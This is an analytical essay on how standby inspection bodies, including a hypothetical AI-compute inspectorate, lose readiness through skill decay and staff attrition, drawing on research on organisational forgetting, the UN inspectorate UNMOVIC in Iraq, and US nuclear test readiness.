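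The 1998 data are weak evidence that an evaluator's skills would fade within days, because the mental tasks included memorising nonsense syllables, which has little in common with interpreting a test result. Wang and colleagues (2013), whose meta-analysis Tatel also summarises, looked only at tasks relevant to organisations. They too found that mental tasks faded more than physical ones, but the loss was only 0.35 standard deviations, and complex tasks generally lasted better than simple ones. In another experiment by Arthur's group, people lost about 0.11 standard deviations on a complex command-and-control simulation after eight weeks. Judgement may therefore last longer than rote memory, but none of these results comes from testing inspectors or evaluators at work.

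Differences in experience also make the comparison harder. Most studies of skill decay in health care tested novices or recent graduates, according to the Australian review, and *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* found little data on senior doctors. A veteran inspector probably loses less skill than a student who has taken a five-hour course, since people who reach a higher level in training tend to perform better later.

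Memory for sequences of steps may need the most attention. In a 1972 study of simulated space flight that Gawron reviews, performance on procedures got much worse after a month without practice, while manual control held up moderately well for three months. Inspectors would similarly need to remember the order in which to install a meter, test it and record the readings. A checklist could cover much of that. For judgement, the agency would do better to test its staff at intervals and base the practice schedule on the results than to borrow a rate of decline from research on golf and surgery.

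### Relearning and warning time

People who have lost a skill rarely have to relearn it from scratch. Swift, one of the earliest experimenters, taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years and then retrained over 11 days. A 1972 review that Gawron cites found that people typically regained their former level in fewer than half the original number of practice trials. In a study of pilots whose skills had slipped since certification, commercial pilots regained proficiency with 25 minutes of instruction on the ground and 1.5 hours in the air. Private pilots needed about 50 minutes on the ground and 2.5 hours in the air.

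Relearning lengthens the response time, and the longer it takes, the more valuable constant practice is. The example order takes eight days when everything is in place. Suppose the practical part of the inspectors' training originally took ten days and they can relearn it in five. They can start while officials spend the first day serving the order, so relearning adds four days and the response time becomes 12 days. With a warning time of 60 days, ministers would have 48 days to decide instead of 52.

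In this example, years of drills would have saved four days. Those days matter only if 8 to 12 days remain after ministers decide. With less time, even a well-practised team would be too late, and with more, a rusty team would still finish in time. A government that expects months of warning could therefore practise less often and plan a good refresher course, but one that expects two weeks would have to keep its inspectors close to their best.

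The US Army considered a similar choice for its pilots. A 1973 survey of Army aviators, which Gawron cites, suggested that excusing them from flying and retraining them later would give units better-qualified pilots at lower cost than the existing flying programme. The survey did not test this directly. An earlier study of military pilots also gives some reason to doubt the value of minimal practice. Pilots who flew only to maintain their proficiency had more deficiencies than those with regular flying duties, and the deficiencies were more common after two years of such flying.

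Relying on relearning has its own risks. The agency would need instructors, working meters and somewhere to train all its inspectors at once, at short notice. Some tasks also have to go right the first time. Tatel gives the example of resuscitation, where the first chest compressions may determine whether the patient lives. Similarly, an inspector who fails to secure a company's records on the first day may find them altered the next. It makes sense to practise such tasks regularly, even when warning time is long, and to leave those where mistakes can be corrected to the refresher course.

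The saving also depends on the inspectors still being on staff. New recruits have to learn the skills for the first time, and in the example order, recruiting and training replacements takes 180 days.

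## Staff: what an organisation loses when specialists leave

If 15% of a team leaves each year, 44% of its original members remain after five years. At 30% a year, 17% remain. An organisation can fill the vacancies, but if it has done no real work in the meantime, the newcomers have never seen anyone carry out the task they were hired to do.

A dormant body is especially prone to losing specialists because it has little real work to offer. People who joined to inspect weapons sites or data centres spend their days on plans and reports, and the most ambitious specialists, who usually have the best offers elsewhere, tend to go first. AI evaluators, for instance, can move to the companies they were supposed to test. The first replacements learn from colleagues who have done the task, and later ones from people who have only heard about it. Experienced staff also take with them a lot of knowledge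 that they never wrote down, because it seemed too obvious or because they could not put it into words.

### The arithmetic of attrition

With a yearly departure rate *q*, the share of the original team left after *t* years is:

share remaining = (1 − *q*)ᵗ

A team that loses 15% of its experienced staff a year halves in a little over four years, and one that loses 30% halves in just under two. Whether that matters depends on how many experienced people the task needs. Suppose the example order needs six inspectors who have taken part in a real inspection, and the agency starts with ten. At 15% a year, it still has six experienced inspectors after three years but only five after four. At 30%, it drops below six in the second year. The agency could keep ten inspectors on its payroll throughout by hiring replacements, so its staffing reports would not show the loss of experience.

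The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave. Suppose half the team has good outside offers and leaves at 25% a year, while the other half leaves at 5%. The departure rate in the first year is still 15%. After five years 51% of the original team remains, compared with the formula's 44%, but only 24% of those with good offers are still there. An agency that tracked only its average departure rate would see retention improve while it lost the people other employers most wanted.

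Some tasks also depend on knowledge that very few people have. If three inspectors know how to reconstruct a company's deleted logs, the chance that all three have left after five years is 17% when the annual departure rate is 15%, and 58% when it is 30%. These figures assume that the departures are independent, but a rumour that the agency is about to close could lead all three to look for other jobs in the same month.

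### How fast organisations forget

Economists have tried to measure a broader loss, organisational forgetting, which is the decline in what an organisation can do as experience goes unused and staff leave. They treat experience as a stock that new work adds to and time wears down:

*E*ₜ = *δ* × *E*ₜ₋₁ + *y*ₜ₋₁

Here *E* is the stock of experience, *y* is output, and *δ* is the share of experience that lasts from one month to the next. If *δ* is 1, the organisation forgets nothing, and its experience equals its total output to date. Researchers can't observe the stock directly, so they record how much labour each ship or aircraft took and look for the value of *δ* that best explains the variation.

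If output holds steady at *y* a month and a share *δ* of experience is kept from each month to the next, experience levels off at *y* ÷ (1 − *δ*). When *δ* is 0.96, that equals 25 months of output. A firm that cuts production to a tenth will eventually have a tenth of the experience. A dormant body has no output, so its experience can only shrink.

The best-known case is the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships in large numbers during the Second World War. In 1990 Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple concluded that the yards lost what they had learned very quickly. The physicist César Hidalgo, quoted by the blogger kingcnut in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts their estimate of the loss at 15% to 25% a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would keep between 3% and 14% of its experience after a year.

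Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used richer data from the US National Archives and found much less forgetting. The data let him allow for changes in what the yards were building. A yard that switches to a more difficult ship needs more labour, and in a model that ignores the switch, the extra hours look like forgetting. Hidalgo gives Thompson's figure as 3% to 6% a month, which would leave between 48% and 69% of the original knowledge after a year. Thompson himself concludes that the rate "may well be zero".

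The evidence from aircraft is harder to dismiss. *Learning and Forgetting*, by Benkard, uses the labour hours for each of the 250 L-1011 airliners that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. The hours per plane fell steadily until the 112th, which took about a sixth as much labour as the first. They then rose, even as Lockheed built more planes. Output had swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, and Lockheed often could not rehire workers it had laid off. The union contract also let senior workers claim better jobs or displace junior colleagues, so a single opening might move up to ten people into work they had to learn.

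Allowing for forgetting greatly improved the fit. Benkard also tested other explanations, including a strike in 1977, but none succeeded. He estimated that Lockheed kept 96% of its experience each month, or 61% over a year. He too had to allow for a change of product, because Lockheed introduced a version with a shorter fuselage in 1978 and only about 70% of the production tasks carried over. Ignoring this change made forgetting look faster than it was.

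Doubling the stock of experience cut the labour per plane by 35% to 40%. A year's halt, with 39% of the experience gone, would therefore make the next plane take roughly 36% to 43% more labour. The cause is still somewhat uncertain. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem* recounts that the economists Nickelsburg and Pilarski, who had analysed costs at the rival manufacturer McDonnell Douglas, asked whether slower production disrupts an assembly line in ways unrelated to forgetting.

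*On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) separates the experience lost when workers leave from the experience lost when their skills fade, which none of the studies above could do. It follows individual paramedics in Mississippi, using about 140,000 ambulance calls from 2001 to 2005 and each paramedic's record back to 1991, and measures the time from the start of a call to the patient's arrival at hospital. Ambulance companies kept about 70% of their experience from one quarter to the next, or about 25% over a year. David and Brachet attribute 62% of the loss to turnover and the rest to fading skills.

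They also estimate that, each quarter, paramedics who stayed with a company kept 77% of their experience, while the company kept 37% of what its former paramedics had known. At these rates, 35% of the stayers' experience would remain after a year, but only 2% of the leavers'.

| Setting | Source of estimate | Loss per month | Left after a year without new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, first estimate | Argote, Beckman and Epple | 15% to 25% | 3% to 14% |
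| Liberty ships, better data | Thompson | 3% to 6%, possibly zero | 48% to 69%, possibly all |
| Lockheed L-1011 | Benkard | 4% | 61% |
| Mississippi ambulances | David and Brachet | about 11% | 24% |

At the other extreme, *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* followed projects at an architectural engineering firm for seven years and found almost no forgetting, possibly because engineers leave behind drawings and calculations that colleagues can reuse. Ambulance crews leave much less for others to reuse, and ambulance companies send whichever crew is closest, so they cannot match the hardest calls to the most experienced people.

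Rapid forgetting does not always make performance much worse. In Mississippi, a paramedic with 50% more experience completed a call, which took 36 minutes on average, about 40 seconds faster. Losing most of a paramedic's experience would add a few minutes to a call at most, whereas a similar loss at Lockheed would have been very expensive. An agency therefore needs to know how much experience improves its work before it worries about how quickly that experience fades.

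These rates differ too much to apply any one of them to inspectors. Over four idle years, a loss of 1% a month would leave 62% of the original experience, and a loss of 4% a month would leave 14%. All of these organisations also kept working, even if some slowed down, so the estimates for a complete stop are extrapolations. Research on organisations that deal with crises is less developed, and Broekema wrote *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context* (2025) partly to encourage more of it.

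### UNMOVIC before the deployment

The United Nations inspectorate for Iraq twice waited years for work. It deployed quickly after the first wait and was closed after the second. The Security Council created this body, the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), in December 1999 to check whether Iraq had given up its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled nuclear weapons. UNMOVIC replaced an earlier commission, UNSCOM, whose inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998.

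Iraq refused to admit the new inspectors from UNMOVIC for almost three years. From 2000, UNMOVIC used the time to train a roster of outside experts it could call up, in courses hosted by governments. Its money came from 0.8% of Iraq's oil revenue under a UN programme, so it did not have to compete for money in annual budgets.

On 8 November 2002 the Security Council ordered Iraq to let the inspectors in, and they began work 19 days later, on 27 November. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth Quarterly Report of the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2003) describes a rapid build-up of inspection and support staff. Hans Blix, UNMOVIC's chairman, told the Council in January that the commission had gone from nothing to 260 staff in Iraq in two months, about 100 of them inspectors. The UN withdrew the inspectors on 17 March 2003, shortly before the American-led invasion. By then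 they had carried out 731 inspections, nearly seven a day, at 411 sites. These totals come from the record of the Security Council's *5710th meeting* (2007), at which Blix's successor, Demetrius Perricos, gave UNMOVIC's final briefing.

UNMOVIC moved quickly partly because it had the roster and did not have to start recruiting when the order came. Only 88 of the 411 sites were new to UN inspectors, so it could also build on earlier inspections at almost four sites in five. The new inspectors knew what to look for because UNSCOM had left a list of unanswered questions. Some people carried over too, including Perricos, who had worked on Iraq since 1991, first for the IAEA. Until late 2002, staff who stayed could also reasonably hope to use their training.

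UNMOVIC took only 19 days to start inspections, but completing its task would have taken much longer. After nearly 16 weeks of inspections it still had disarmament questions to settle, and it gave the Council a list of the main remaining tasks on 19 March, two days after the withdrawal. The IAEA thought it could have delivered a thorough assessment of Iraq's nuclear capabilities within a few more months. A planner who counted only the days to the first inspection would badly underestimate the warning time such a task needs.

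### The second wait

After the invasion, the United States and its allies searched for weapons themselves. Their Iraq Survey Group had 1,400 experts, and UNMOVIC had no access to its interviews, site reports or supporting documents. UNMOVIC's staff soon began to leave. In early 2004, less than a year after the withdrawal, its advisory board was worried about "further resignations of expert staff", according to UN News' *UN panel ready to inspect for prohibited arms at Security Council’s request*. The board still wanted UNMOVIC to be ready to monitor Iraq if the Council asked.

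The Council did not ask, but it also could not agree on how to close the commission. Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, explains the deadlock in its *Update Report No. 10*. The United States and Britain wanted the closing resolution to mention the Iraq Survey Group's findings. Russia objected that UNMOVIC had not seen the evidence behind those findings, and preferred a final report by UNMOVIC. Members also disagreed about whether to keep a roster of experts. UNMOVIC kept reporting every three months, though it had no substantial functions.

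UNMOVIC's staff did find useful work, such as studying satellite images and tracing looted equipment, some of which had turned up in Jordan and the Netherlands (Security Council Report, 2006). They also wrote a history of Iraq's weapons programmes and kept training the roster, which had 380 experts by 2007. The last of the 39 courses, on petrochemical technology, ended in Qatar on 22 June 2007, a week before the Security Council closed the commission.

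The courses could maintain a list of trained people, but they could not give newcomers experience of inspecting in Iraq. UNMOVIC's information also went out of date. Perricos told the UN Security Council that his staff had lost track of more than 7,900 pieces of equipment with both civilian and military uses. At Iraq's main chemical weapons site, someone had broken into bunkers that Iraqi officials had sealed under UN observation in 1994, so the UN's record of what was inside was no longer reliable. An AI agency's register of chips and data centres would also become unreliable if inspectors stopped checking it.

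Fourteen of the Council's 15 members voted to end UNMOVIC's mandate immediately, and Russia abstained. The commission still had unspent funds, so lack of money was not the problem. The United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors’ Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007) records that these funds went to development. There was a good case for closing the commission. Neither UNMOVIC nor the Iraq Survey Group had found stockpiles of banned weapons, Iraq had a new government, and Britain argued that the inspectors had been unable to do their job for some time. But UNMOVIC's staff knew how to inspect an uncooperative country's weapons programmes, and that knowledge could have been useful elsewhere.

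The day of the vote was also Perricos's last working day. He said he hoped the expertise would not be "dispersed and lost". According to Security Council Report's *Iraq (UNMOVIC)* (2007), how to preserve it was still undecided that October, and some staff had apparently received three-month contract extensions to sort the archives. Some of the expertise survived. In 2013 the UN chose Åke Sellström, a former UNSCOM inspector, to lead its investigation of chemical weapons in Syria. By then, though, the UN depended on where former inspectors happened to be and whether they were willing to return.

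The two gaps in inspections were similar in length, so time without inspections cannot explain the difference on its own. UN inspectors were out of Iraq for 47 months before the 2002 deployment, although UNMOVIC existed for only the last 35 of them, and 51 months passed between UNMOVIC's withdrawal and its closure. During the first gap UNMOVIC was growing and had a plausible prospect of deployment, but neither was true during the second. Nobody tested whether it could still have deployed quickly in 2007, so how much of that ability it had lost is uncertain.

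### What documents, interviews and mentoring can preserve

UNMOVIC left behind papers, photographs, videotapes, equipment and chemical agents. Its history of the Iraqi programmes includes lessons for future inspectors. Before putting the history online, staff removed technical details that could help someone make weapons, as well as the names of people, companies and countries. The archive was classified on the same principles. These precautions were sensible, but a future inspectorate would need permission to see the material it would probably want most.

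It would also need someone who knew where to look. Shortly before UNMOVIC closed, an article from the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, proposed a small technical staff for the UN Secretary-General. The staff would also look after the archive, and the UN would choose them partly to maintain its institutional memory. They could tell a new inspector which file mattered and which of its conclusions later proved wrong.

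In his last briefing, Perricos said that some of the know-how of Iraq's weapons makers was in blueprints, test results and production "cookbooks", and some was only in the memories of those who had taken part. The same distinction applies to inspectors. For the example order, documents could preserve the steps for fitting a meter, earlier readings from each site and the reasoning behind the legal definition of a large training run. They would be much less help to an inspector deciding whether to spend another day questioning a company about its odd explanation for a spike in power use.

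An interview with a departing inspector can capture part of that judgement. The interviewer could ask about a past inspection, including what the inspector noticed, what they ignored and which leads produced nothing. Experts often leave out steps they do automatically, so the interview works best when the interviewer knows the job well enough to notice the gaps. The agency should also interview serving inspectors regularly, since someone who resigns may have only a few weeks left and little reason to spend them explaining old cases.

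Mentoring can pass on knowledge that people find hard to describe, because the newcomer watches, tries the task and gets corrected, but the two people have to overlap. If a team of 20 loses 15% of its staff a year, three people leave. Giving each replacement six months alongside the person they replace costs one and a half extra salaries a year, or 7.5% of the pay bill. At a 30% departure rate, the cost doubles. Few people give six months' notice, so the agency would have to hire ahead of expected vacancies.

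Organisations often fail to use well-known methods for retaining knowledge. *Tolerated organizational forgetting in the U.S. Air Force*, a 2024 dissertation, examines knowledge loss that occurs among the service's civilian employees even though such methods exist. Keeping staff longer would reduce the need for these methods, but it can conflict with keeping their skills in regular use. David and Brachet point out that flexible schedules may persuade staff to stay, while stricter ones can prevent the long gaps in which skills fade.

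Mentoring also depends on newcomers watching real work. In a dormant body, an experienced inspector can describe an inspection or act one out, but the newcomer does not see how a real company responds under pressure. If a team loses 15% of its members a year, only about a fifth of the original members remain to teach the others after ten years without a real inspection. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and many of the people who ran its tests have retired.

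## Nuclear test readiness: the decline of a whole system

A 1993 presidential directive, issued the year after the last American nuclear test, requires the government to be able to test again within 24 to 36 months of an order. Officials have usually said since then that it could. Over the same period experienced staff left, the equipment aged and the separate budget for readiness disappeared. Repairs between 2003 and 2006 restored some of the lost ability. By 2011 officials still estimated that the government could meet the requirement, mainly because they had changed their assumptions about the test and the law.

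*Ready, Set, Getting to Go* (Steeves, 2020) traces the requirement to 1961, when the Soviet Union suddenly ended a pause in testing and carried out 57 tests before the end of the year. The United States struggled to respond. Congress suspended American tests in 1992, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), the ban ends if a foreign state tests after September 1996. Several have, so the United States now refrains from testing only as a matter of policy. President Clinton set the 24-to-36-month deadline in November 1993, a month after a Chinese test. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains American warheads, must meet it.

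When the United States tested regularly, preparing a test normally took about 18 months, and sometimes more than 36. For an ordinary test, the directive's deadline therefore leaves only 6 to 18 months to rebuild whatever has lapsed.

### What a test needs

In an underground test, crews lower a nuclear device and a rack of instruments into a deep shaft, fill the shaft so that radioactive gas cannot escape, and set off the device. The instruments have fractions of a microsecond to send their readings up the cables. Crews then drill into the blast zone for samples, which help scientists work out how the device performed. NNSA divides the work into 15 specialised areas, which Steeves lists and which fall roughly into these stages:

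- making the device: nuclear design, weapons engineering and assembly
- getting it into the ground: storage and transportation, insertion of the device into its canister, emplacement and stemming (lowering the canister and filling the hole), and containment (designing the shaft and its plugs to keep radioactive material underground)
- firing and measuring: timing and control, arming and firing, diagnostics (the instruments), and the activities of the test control centre
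- finding out what happened: post-shot drilling and nuclear chemistry
- work that continues throughout: security, and test integration, which fits the other areas together

A full test needs all 15 areas. If each had a 95% chance of being ready on time, and the chances were independent, the chance that all would be ready would be 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. To reach 90% overall, each area would need a chance of about 99.3%. Staff could repair some weak areas after the order, which would improve the odds. But even if all 15 teams are ready, they may never have worked together on a test, and Steeves considers this organisational problem as daunting as the shortages of people and equipment.

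At the old system's peak, about 4,000 people at Los Alamos, one of the three national weapons laboratories, contributed to testing, and the Nevada site employed another 7,000.

### Decline, repair and a second decline

For the first few years, the staff and equipment were still in place and active, and confidence in meeting the deadline was high, according to the Department of Energy's May 2011 readiness report. Several reviews then found that people had left and some capabilities had deteriorated. By 2003 the department thought that preparing even a technically simple test was more likely to take 36 months than 24, and it expected the 36-month limit to become harder to meet. In 2002 the House of Representatives was already considering a bill calling for a plan to cut the response time to one year, according to AIP's *DOD Authorization Bill Supports Changes in Nuclear Test Readiness* (2002).

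Congress began funding repairs in 2003. NNSA updated its test plans and brought the safety analyses up to newer standards. It made new neutron generators, which a test needs, to replace stored ones that had passed their expiry dates. Scientists and technicians restored important instruments and practised using them again.

The largest rehearsal was Unicorn, a July 2006 subcritical experiment, in which conventional explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Earlier subcritical experiments had used a different layout, but crews set up Unicorn vertically, much as they would a nuclear test. They used one of the cranes kept for testing and most of the equipment needed to fill a test shaft. The experiment exposed many problems that NNSA might otherwise have discovered only after a president ordered a test. By the end of fiscal year 2006, the department believed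 it had regained a solid 24-month capability.

About three years of work had therefore cut the estimate by a year. This is encouraging evidence that a partly decayed capacity can recover, though the department was judging its own recovery and never had to prove it with a test. The repairs also began only 11 years after the last test, when more veterans of testing were available to help, whereas a similar programme starting in 2026 would come 34 years after it.

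Funding for test readiness peaked in the same fiscal year as Unicorn and then fell. Since fiscal year 2010 NNSA has had no separate budget for it, and other programmes pay for any remaining readiness work. By 2011 the department had ended many activities that served only test readiness. It reported that several elements on the critical path, the slowest chain of steps in preparing a test, had eroded over the two decades since testing stopped.

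### Empty posts and retired experts

In August 2006 NNSA and its partner organisations listed 411 posts they would have to fill for a test, and classed 78 as key and 333 as critical. The 2011 report, which updated only some of the data, shows 59 of these posts vacant, or 14%. Sixteen of the vacancies were for field monitors, whom a federal radiation team could have supplied, and two were for an instrument that managers no longer expected to need. Excluding those 18 vacancies, about 10% of the posts were vacant.

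The vacant tenth included jobs that only one person would hold. The contractor that ran the Nevada site had nobody assigned as project manager, construction manager or cable superintendent. It also couldn't be sure of covering the posts it had filled, because it had assigned 128 people to 155 posts, and some of them might be needed in two posts at the same time.

The records had also deteriorated. The figures for Los Alamos dated from fiscal year 2003, and vacancies there were discovered when the people assigned to the posts no longer appeared in the laboratory's directory. The department said funding shortages had kept staff from updating the databases. Cuts to a standby capacity can therefore remove the means of detecting the damage they cause.

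NNSA had no funded programme to train replacements for the key posts and could not fully evaluate their competence. An examiner can watch someone connect instruments or operate a crane, but only a nuclear test would show whether a containment designer's plugs held.

Retired staff were a partial substitute. In 1997 the Nevada site set up a Retiree Corps to recruit former employees with test experience as mentors, trainers and advisers. It had about 74 members in 2011, none of whom counted towards the 411 posts. At least a fifth of its present and former members had worked on test readiness activities.

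The department listed three limits on what the corps could do. Its members were ageing, and fewer were in good health each year. They knew older technology, which made their skills less useful with modern equipment. They also knew little about current nuclear safety rules. The ageing problem has become much worse since then. A specialist who was 50 at the last test was 69 when the department published its report and would be 84 in 2026. Even someone who was 35 at the last test would be 69 in 2026.

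### Cranes, drills and cables

NNSA's rule was to maintain only those capabilities that no other programme used and that it could not rebuild within the response time. It sensibly let some roads, utilities and crew facilities deteriorate, because workers could restore them during other preparations. Staff also stopped tracking stocks of special steel, which suppliers had once sold mostly in bulk after long waits but now delivered quickly in small lots.

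Three cranes remained that could lower a test package. In late 2010 the manufacturer inspected them and found them in good overall condition, with spare parts still available. But they were more than 27 years old, and the department was unsure whether they would last another ten years. Two could each lift about 100 tons, somewhat less than a complex test package weighs. The third could lift about 200 tons, or more than 500 with an attachment.

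The drilling equipment was harder to replace. One rig, designed to drill wide and very straight shafts, had been in storage since the mid-1990s. It was the only known machine that could clean or repair an existing test shaft. The two or three companies that had once drilled such wide holes had stopped, and their rigs were gone. A second rig, for taking samples after an explosion, had last done this work in 2004. Staff ran its basic systems twice a year.

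Cable may have been the tightest constraint. No manufacturer still made some of the specialised types, and the department doubted that one would restart production for a single test. The stock was judged sufficient for one test if crews discarded the top two layers on each spool and added blocks to stop gas escaping through the cables. That could leave too little for a second test, and resolving a fault in a weapon would probably take a series of tests. One of the cameras for inspecting test shafts was on loan to the Atomic Testing Museum in Las Vegas, though NNSA could have it back.

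NNSA also deliberately reduced the capacity. The Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories had used different systems to lower devices into shafts. After a study in fiscal year 2008, NNSA kept the Los Alamos wire-rope system ready and stored the Livermore equipment without maintaining it. This saved little money directly because storage was cheap. The greater benefit was that staff had only one method to practise and one set of parts to buy. However, they no longer had a well-maintained alternative if the wire-rope system failed.

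### Better estimates without better readiness

Despite this, the department reported in 2011 that its estimates of response time had stabilised or even improved since 2009. This was because the assumptions behind the estimates had changed, and the department acknowledged that it was "not due to any actual improvement" in equipment or preparation.

Earlier planning had centred on a fully instrumented test to investigate a fault in a weapon, under the safety and environmental rules then in force. Many of those rules were newer than the last test or had never applied to testing, so NNSA had almost no experience from which to estimate how long full compliance would take. In March 2010, a task force that included the directors of all three weapons laboratories instead assumed that a president would order a test only in a national emergency or something similar, would waive the rules that got in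 the way, and would have as much extra money as the work needed. The 2011 assessment also assumed these waivers, along with simpler instruments.

The task force also distinguished tests by purpose. A very simple test, to answer another country's test or show that American weapons still worked, could take as little as 6 to 10 months. A fully instrumented test of a complex problem would take 24 to 36 months, and tests for a new type of weapon might take up to 60. In Defense Daily's *DoE Could be Ready to Go With Minimal Nuke Test in Nevada*, a Pentagon official likewise describes two kinds of test: a quick one with limited instruments, possible within months, and a fuller one that would gather much more data.

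The simple test would show that the weapon exploded, but might reveal little about why an ageing weapon was underperforming. The fastest version would also conflict with a treaty with Russia that requires 200 days' notice (about six and a half months).

| Date | Official figure | Test and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Requirement of 24 to 36 months | Planned mainly around a fully instrumented test |
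| By 2003 | About 36 months, with less confidence in 24 | Even for a technically simple test |
| 2006 | 24 months | After the repairs, and possibly less for a simpler test |
| 2010 to 2011 | 24 to 36 months, or 6 to 10 for a very simple test | Legal waivers and extra money |
| 2022 | Requirement of 36 months | Existing weapon, limited instruments, legal barriers overcome |

The new assumptions were reasonable. A president who considered a test urgent might well waive environmental rules, and a government that only wanted to send a signal would not need thousands of instruments. The department's 2011 report also describes responding to another country's test as the main remaining purpose of readiness, apart from dealing with an unforeseen technical problem. But because the assumptions changed, comparing the new estimates with the old ones cannot show whether the capacity has decayed. Someone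 who saw only the number of months would miss the retirements and the ageing cable.

NNSA could have avoided this by estimating the time for the same test under the same conditions in every report and listing new scenarios separately. An agency responsible for the example order could do the same at almost no cost. It would have to say each time whether its eight days included a court challenge by the company or assumed that the company would let inspectors in immediately.

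### Practice without a nuclear explosion

NNSA stays ready to test mainly by using the people and facilities a test would need in its everyday work on the weapons stockpile. Subcritical experiments come closest to a nuclear test. They require working underground with plutonium and high explosives, taking measurements at very high speed, and coordinating large teams from several organisations. Other work also helps, such as extending the lives of old warheads, which keeps staff used to handling and modifying nuclear devices.

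This is efficient, because the experiments would go ahead anyway and they maintain readiness as a by-product. But their main purpose is to collect data about weapons, and they provide little or no realistic practice in some of the 15 areas.

| Part of a test | Related work that exercises it | What gets little or no practice |
|---|---|---|
| Handling the device | Warhead maintenance and experiments with plutonium | Preparing a device for a full test |
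| Lowering it and filling the shaft | Unicorn | The weight and depth of a full test |
| Instruments | High-speed measurements in subcritical experiments | Measuring a nuclear explosion |
| Containment | Very little, since subcritical experiments have no nuclear yield to contain | Designing plugs that hold back radioactive gas |
| Post-shot drilling | Short runs of the stored rig | Drilling into a fresh blast zone |

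Containment is the most worrying gap, because a mistake could release radioactive gas into the air. Wendee Brunish, a retired head of the containment group at Los Alamos, told Steeves that the expertise to produce and evaluate containment designs would soon be almost gone. Small tests may need more care than large ones, because their explosions can be harder to contain.

The amount of practice staff get also depends on how often experiments happen. NNSA carried out 26 subcritical experiments between 1997 and the 2011 report, or nearly two a year. The Congressional Research Service puts the total at 34 by May 2024, which implies eight in the following 13 years, or about one every 20 months. Staff get practice during the preparation for each experiment, which takes much longer than the experiment itself, but newcomers had far fewer chances to work on one from start to finish. In 2023 NNSA officials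 said they planned to reach three a year by the end of the decade.

That plan needs more underground space. ExchangeMonitor (2026) reports that work in Nevada includes a new access shaft and a new test facility. One member of Congress warned that any disruption to funding could delay the work. When readiness depends on another programme, delays to that programme also delay readiness.

Other experiments may preserve some of the same skills. On 30 September 2026, NNSA set off a chemical explosion underground in Nevada, with the stated purpose of improving its ability to detect small nuclear explosions (NNSA, 2026). Crews probably used some of those skills in firing and measurement.

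### Atrophy, science and regulation

Steeves, a US Air Force officer, concludes that the equipment for safe underground testing has "atrophied severely". He reports that the large crane that could handle a test package had gone for salvage. The wire ropes needed strength tests, and the specialised cables had spent almost 30 years in the desert heat. NNSA would also have to regain the ability to make the expanding grout and the epoxies that seal the shaft. He thinks these problems would make a two-to-three-year timetable very hard to meet.

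He relies heavily on conversations with veteran testers, who know the work better than anyone but may overestimate how hard their knowledge is to replace. He does not estimate the response time himself. Still, his account fits the doubts the department had raised about the cranes and cables nine years earlier.

Steeves thinks the biggest obstacle is finding somewhere to test, which is a different problem from atrophy. The Nevada site has 33 shafts, though they may no longer be open and stable. But the Las Vegas area grew from 25,000 people in 1951 to 700,000 in 1992 and 2.7 million by the time he wrote. He thinks anything beyond very small tests there is highly unlikely.

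Losing some of the ability to test may also have mattered less than it appears. Scientists now study weapons with powerful X-ray machines, lasers, supercomputers and data from old tests. Joseph Martz, a senior scientist at Los Alamos, told Steeves that nuclear testing had been "the world's biggest shortcut". It let scientists check whether a weapon worked without understanding all the details. Once testing ended, they had to model the physics much more closely. From 1996 to 2020, the directors of the weapons laboratories reported every year that they did not need a nuclear test to certify the warheads.

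Better science reduces the chance that the United States will need a test to investigate a fault in a weapon. It does much less to help crews lower a canister or seal a shaft if a president orders a test anyway. The government has done much better at maintaining confidence in the weapons than at maintaining the ability to test them.

A 2012 National Academies study, which the Congressional Research Service summarises, found that environmental, health and safety rules did more to determine the response time than technical requirements or the need to restore equipment. This supports a different argument from Steeves's, but the two need not conflict. In an invented example, if legal approvals take 30 months, the technical work takes 18, and both can be done at the same time, the response time is 30 months. If the equipment then decays until the technical work takes 28 months, the response time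 is still 30, so the decline has no visible effect.

The equipment's decay becomes visible when a president waives the rules. A waiver would have cut the response time from 30 months to 18 before the equipment decayed, but only to 28 afterwards. The more a government relies on emergency waivers, the more the condition of its people and equipment matters. The National Academies study came out eight years before Steeves's article, so it cannot show that regulation was still the slower chain in 2020, let alone in 2026.

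### From the 2022 policy to 2026

In 2022 the Biden administration set a policy that the United States must be ready to carry out an underground test within 36 months, using an existing weapon and limited instruments. The policy assumes that the government can overcome the legal barriers. Under the 1993 directive, 36 months was the upper limit for a test that NNSA usually planned to be fully instrumented. The 2022 policy therefore allows the same maximum time for an easier task, although NNSA may be able to do it faster. In October 2025, ExchangeMonitor (2025) still gave estimates of 24 to 36 months, or 6 to 10 months for a simple test.

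Later that month President Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and that the process would begin immediately. In an interview soon afterwards, he said that the United States would test "like other countries do" (The Washington Times, 2025). Even if he had ordered the simplest underground test, the official estimate would have put the explosion between late April and late August 2026. In mid-December the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear whether or how policy would change.

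The Washington Times also reported that a pending defence bill would end the moratorium. The clause the newspaper quoted lifts the ban once a foreign state has tested. Congress passed that clause in 1992, so the bill did not create a new power to test.

In May 2026 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a Senate hearing that the reliability of American weapons did not require explosive tests, but that the president might have other reasons for one. The exchange appears in the Office of Senator Jacky Rosen's *Rosen Pushes Energy Secretary to Admit Explosive Nuclear Testing is Not Needed* (2026), which presents excerpts chosen by an opponent of testing. Wright's distinction matters for readiness because a test ordered for political reasons could come with little warning, while a slowly emerging fault in a weapon might give NNSA longer to prepare.

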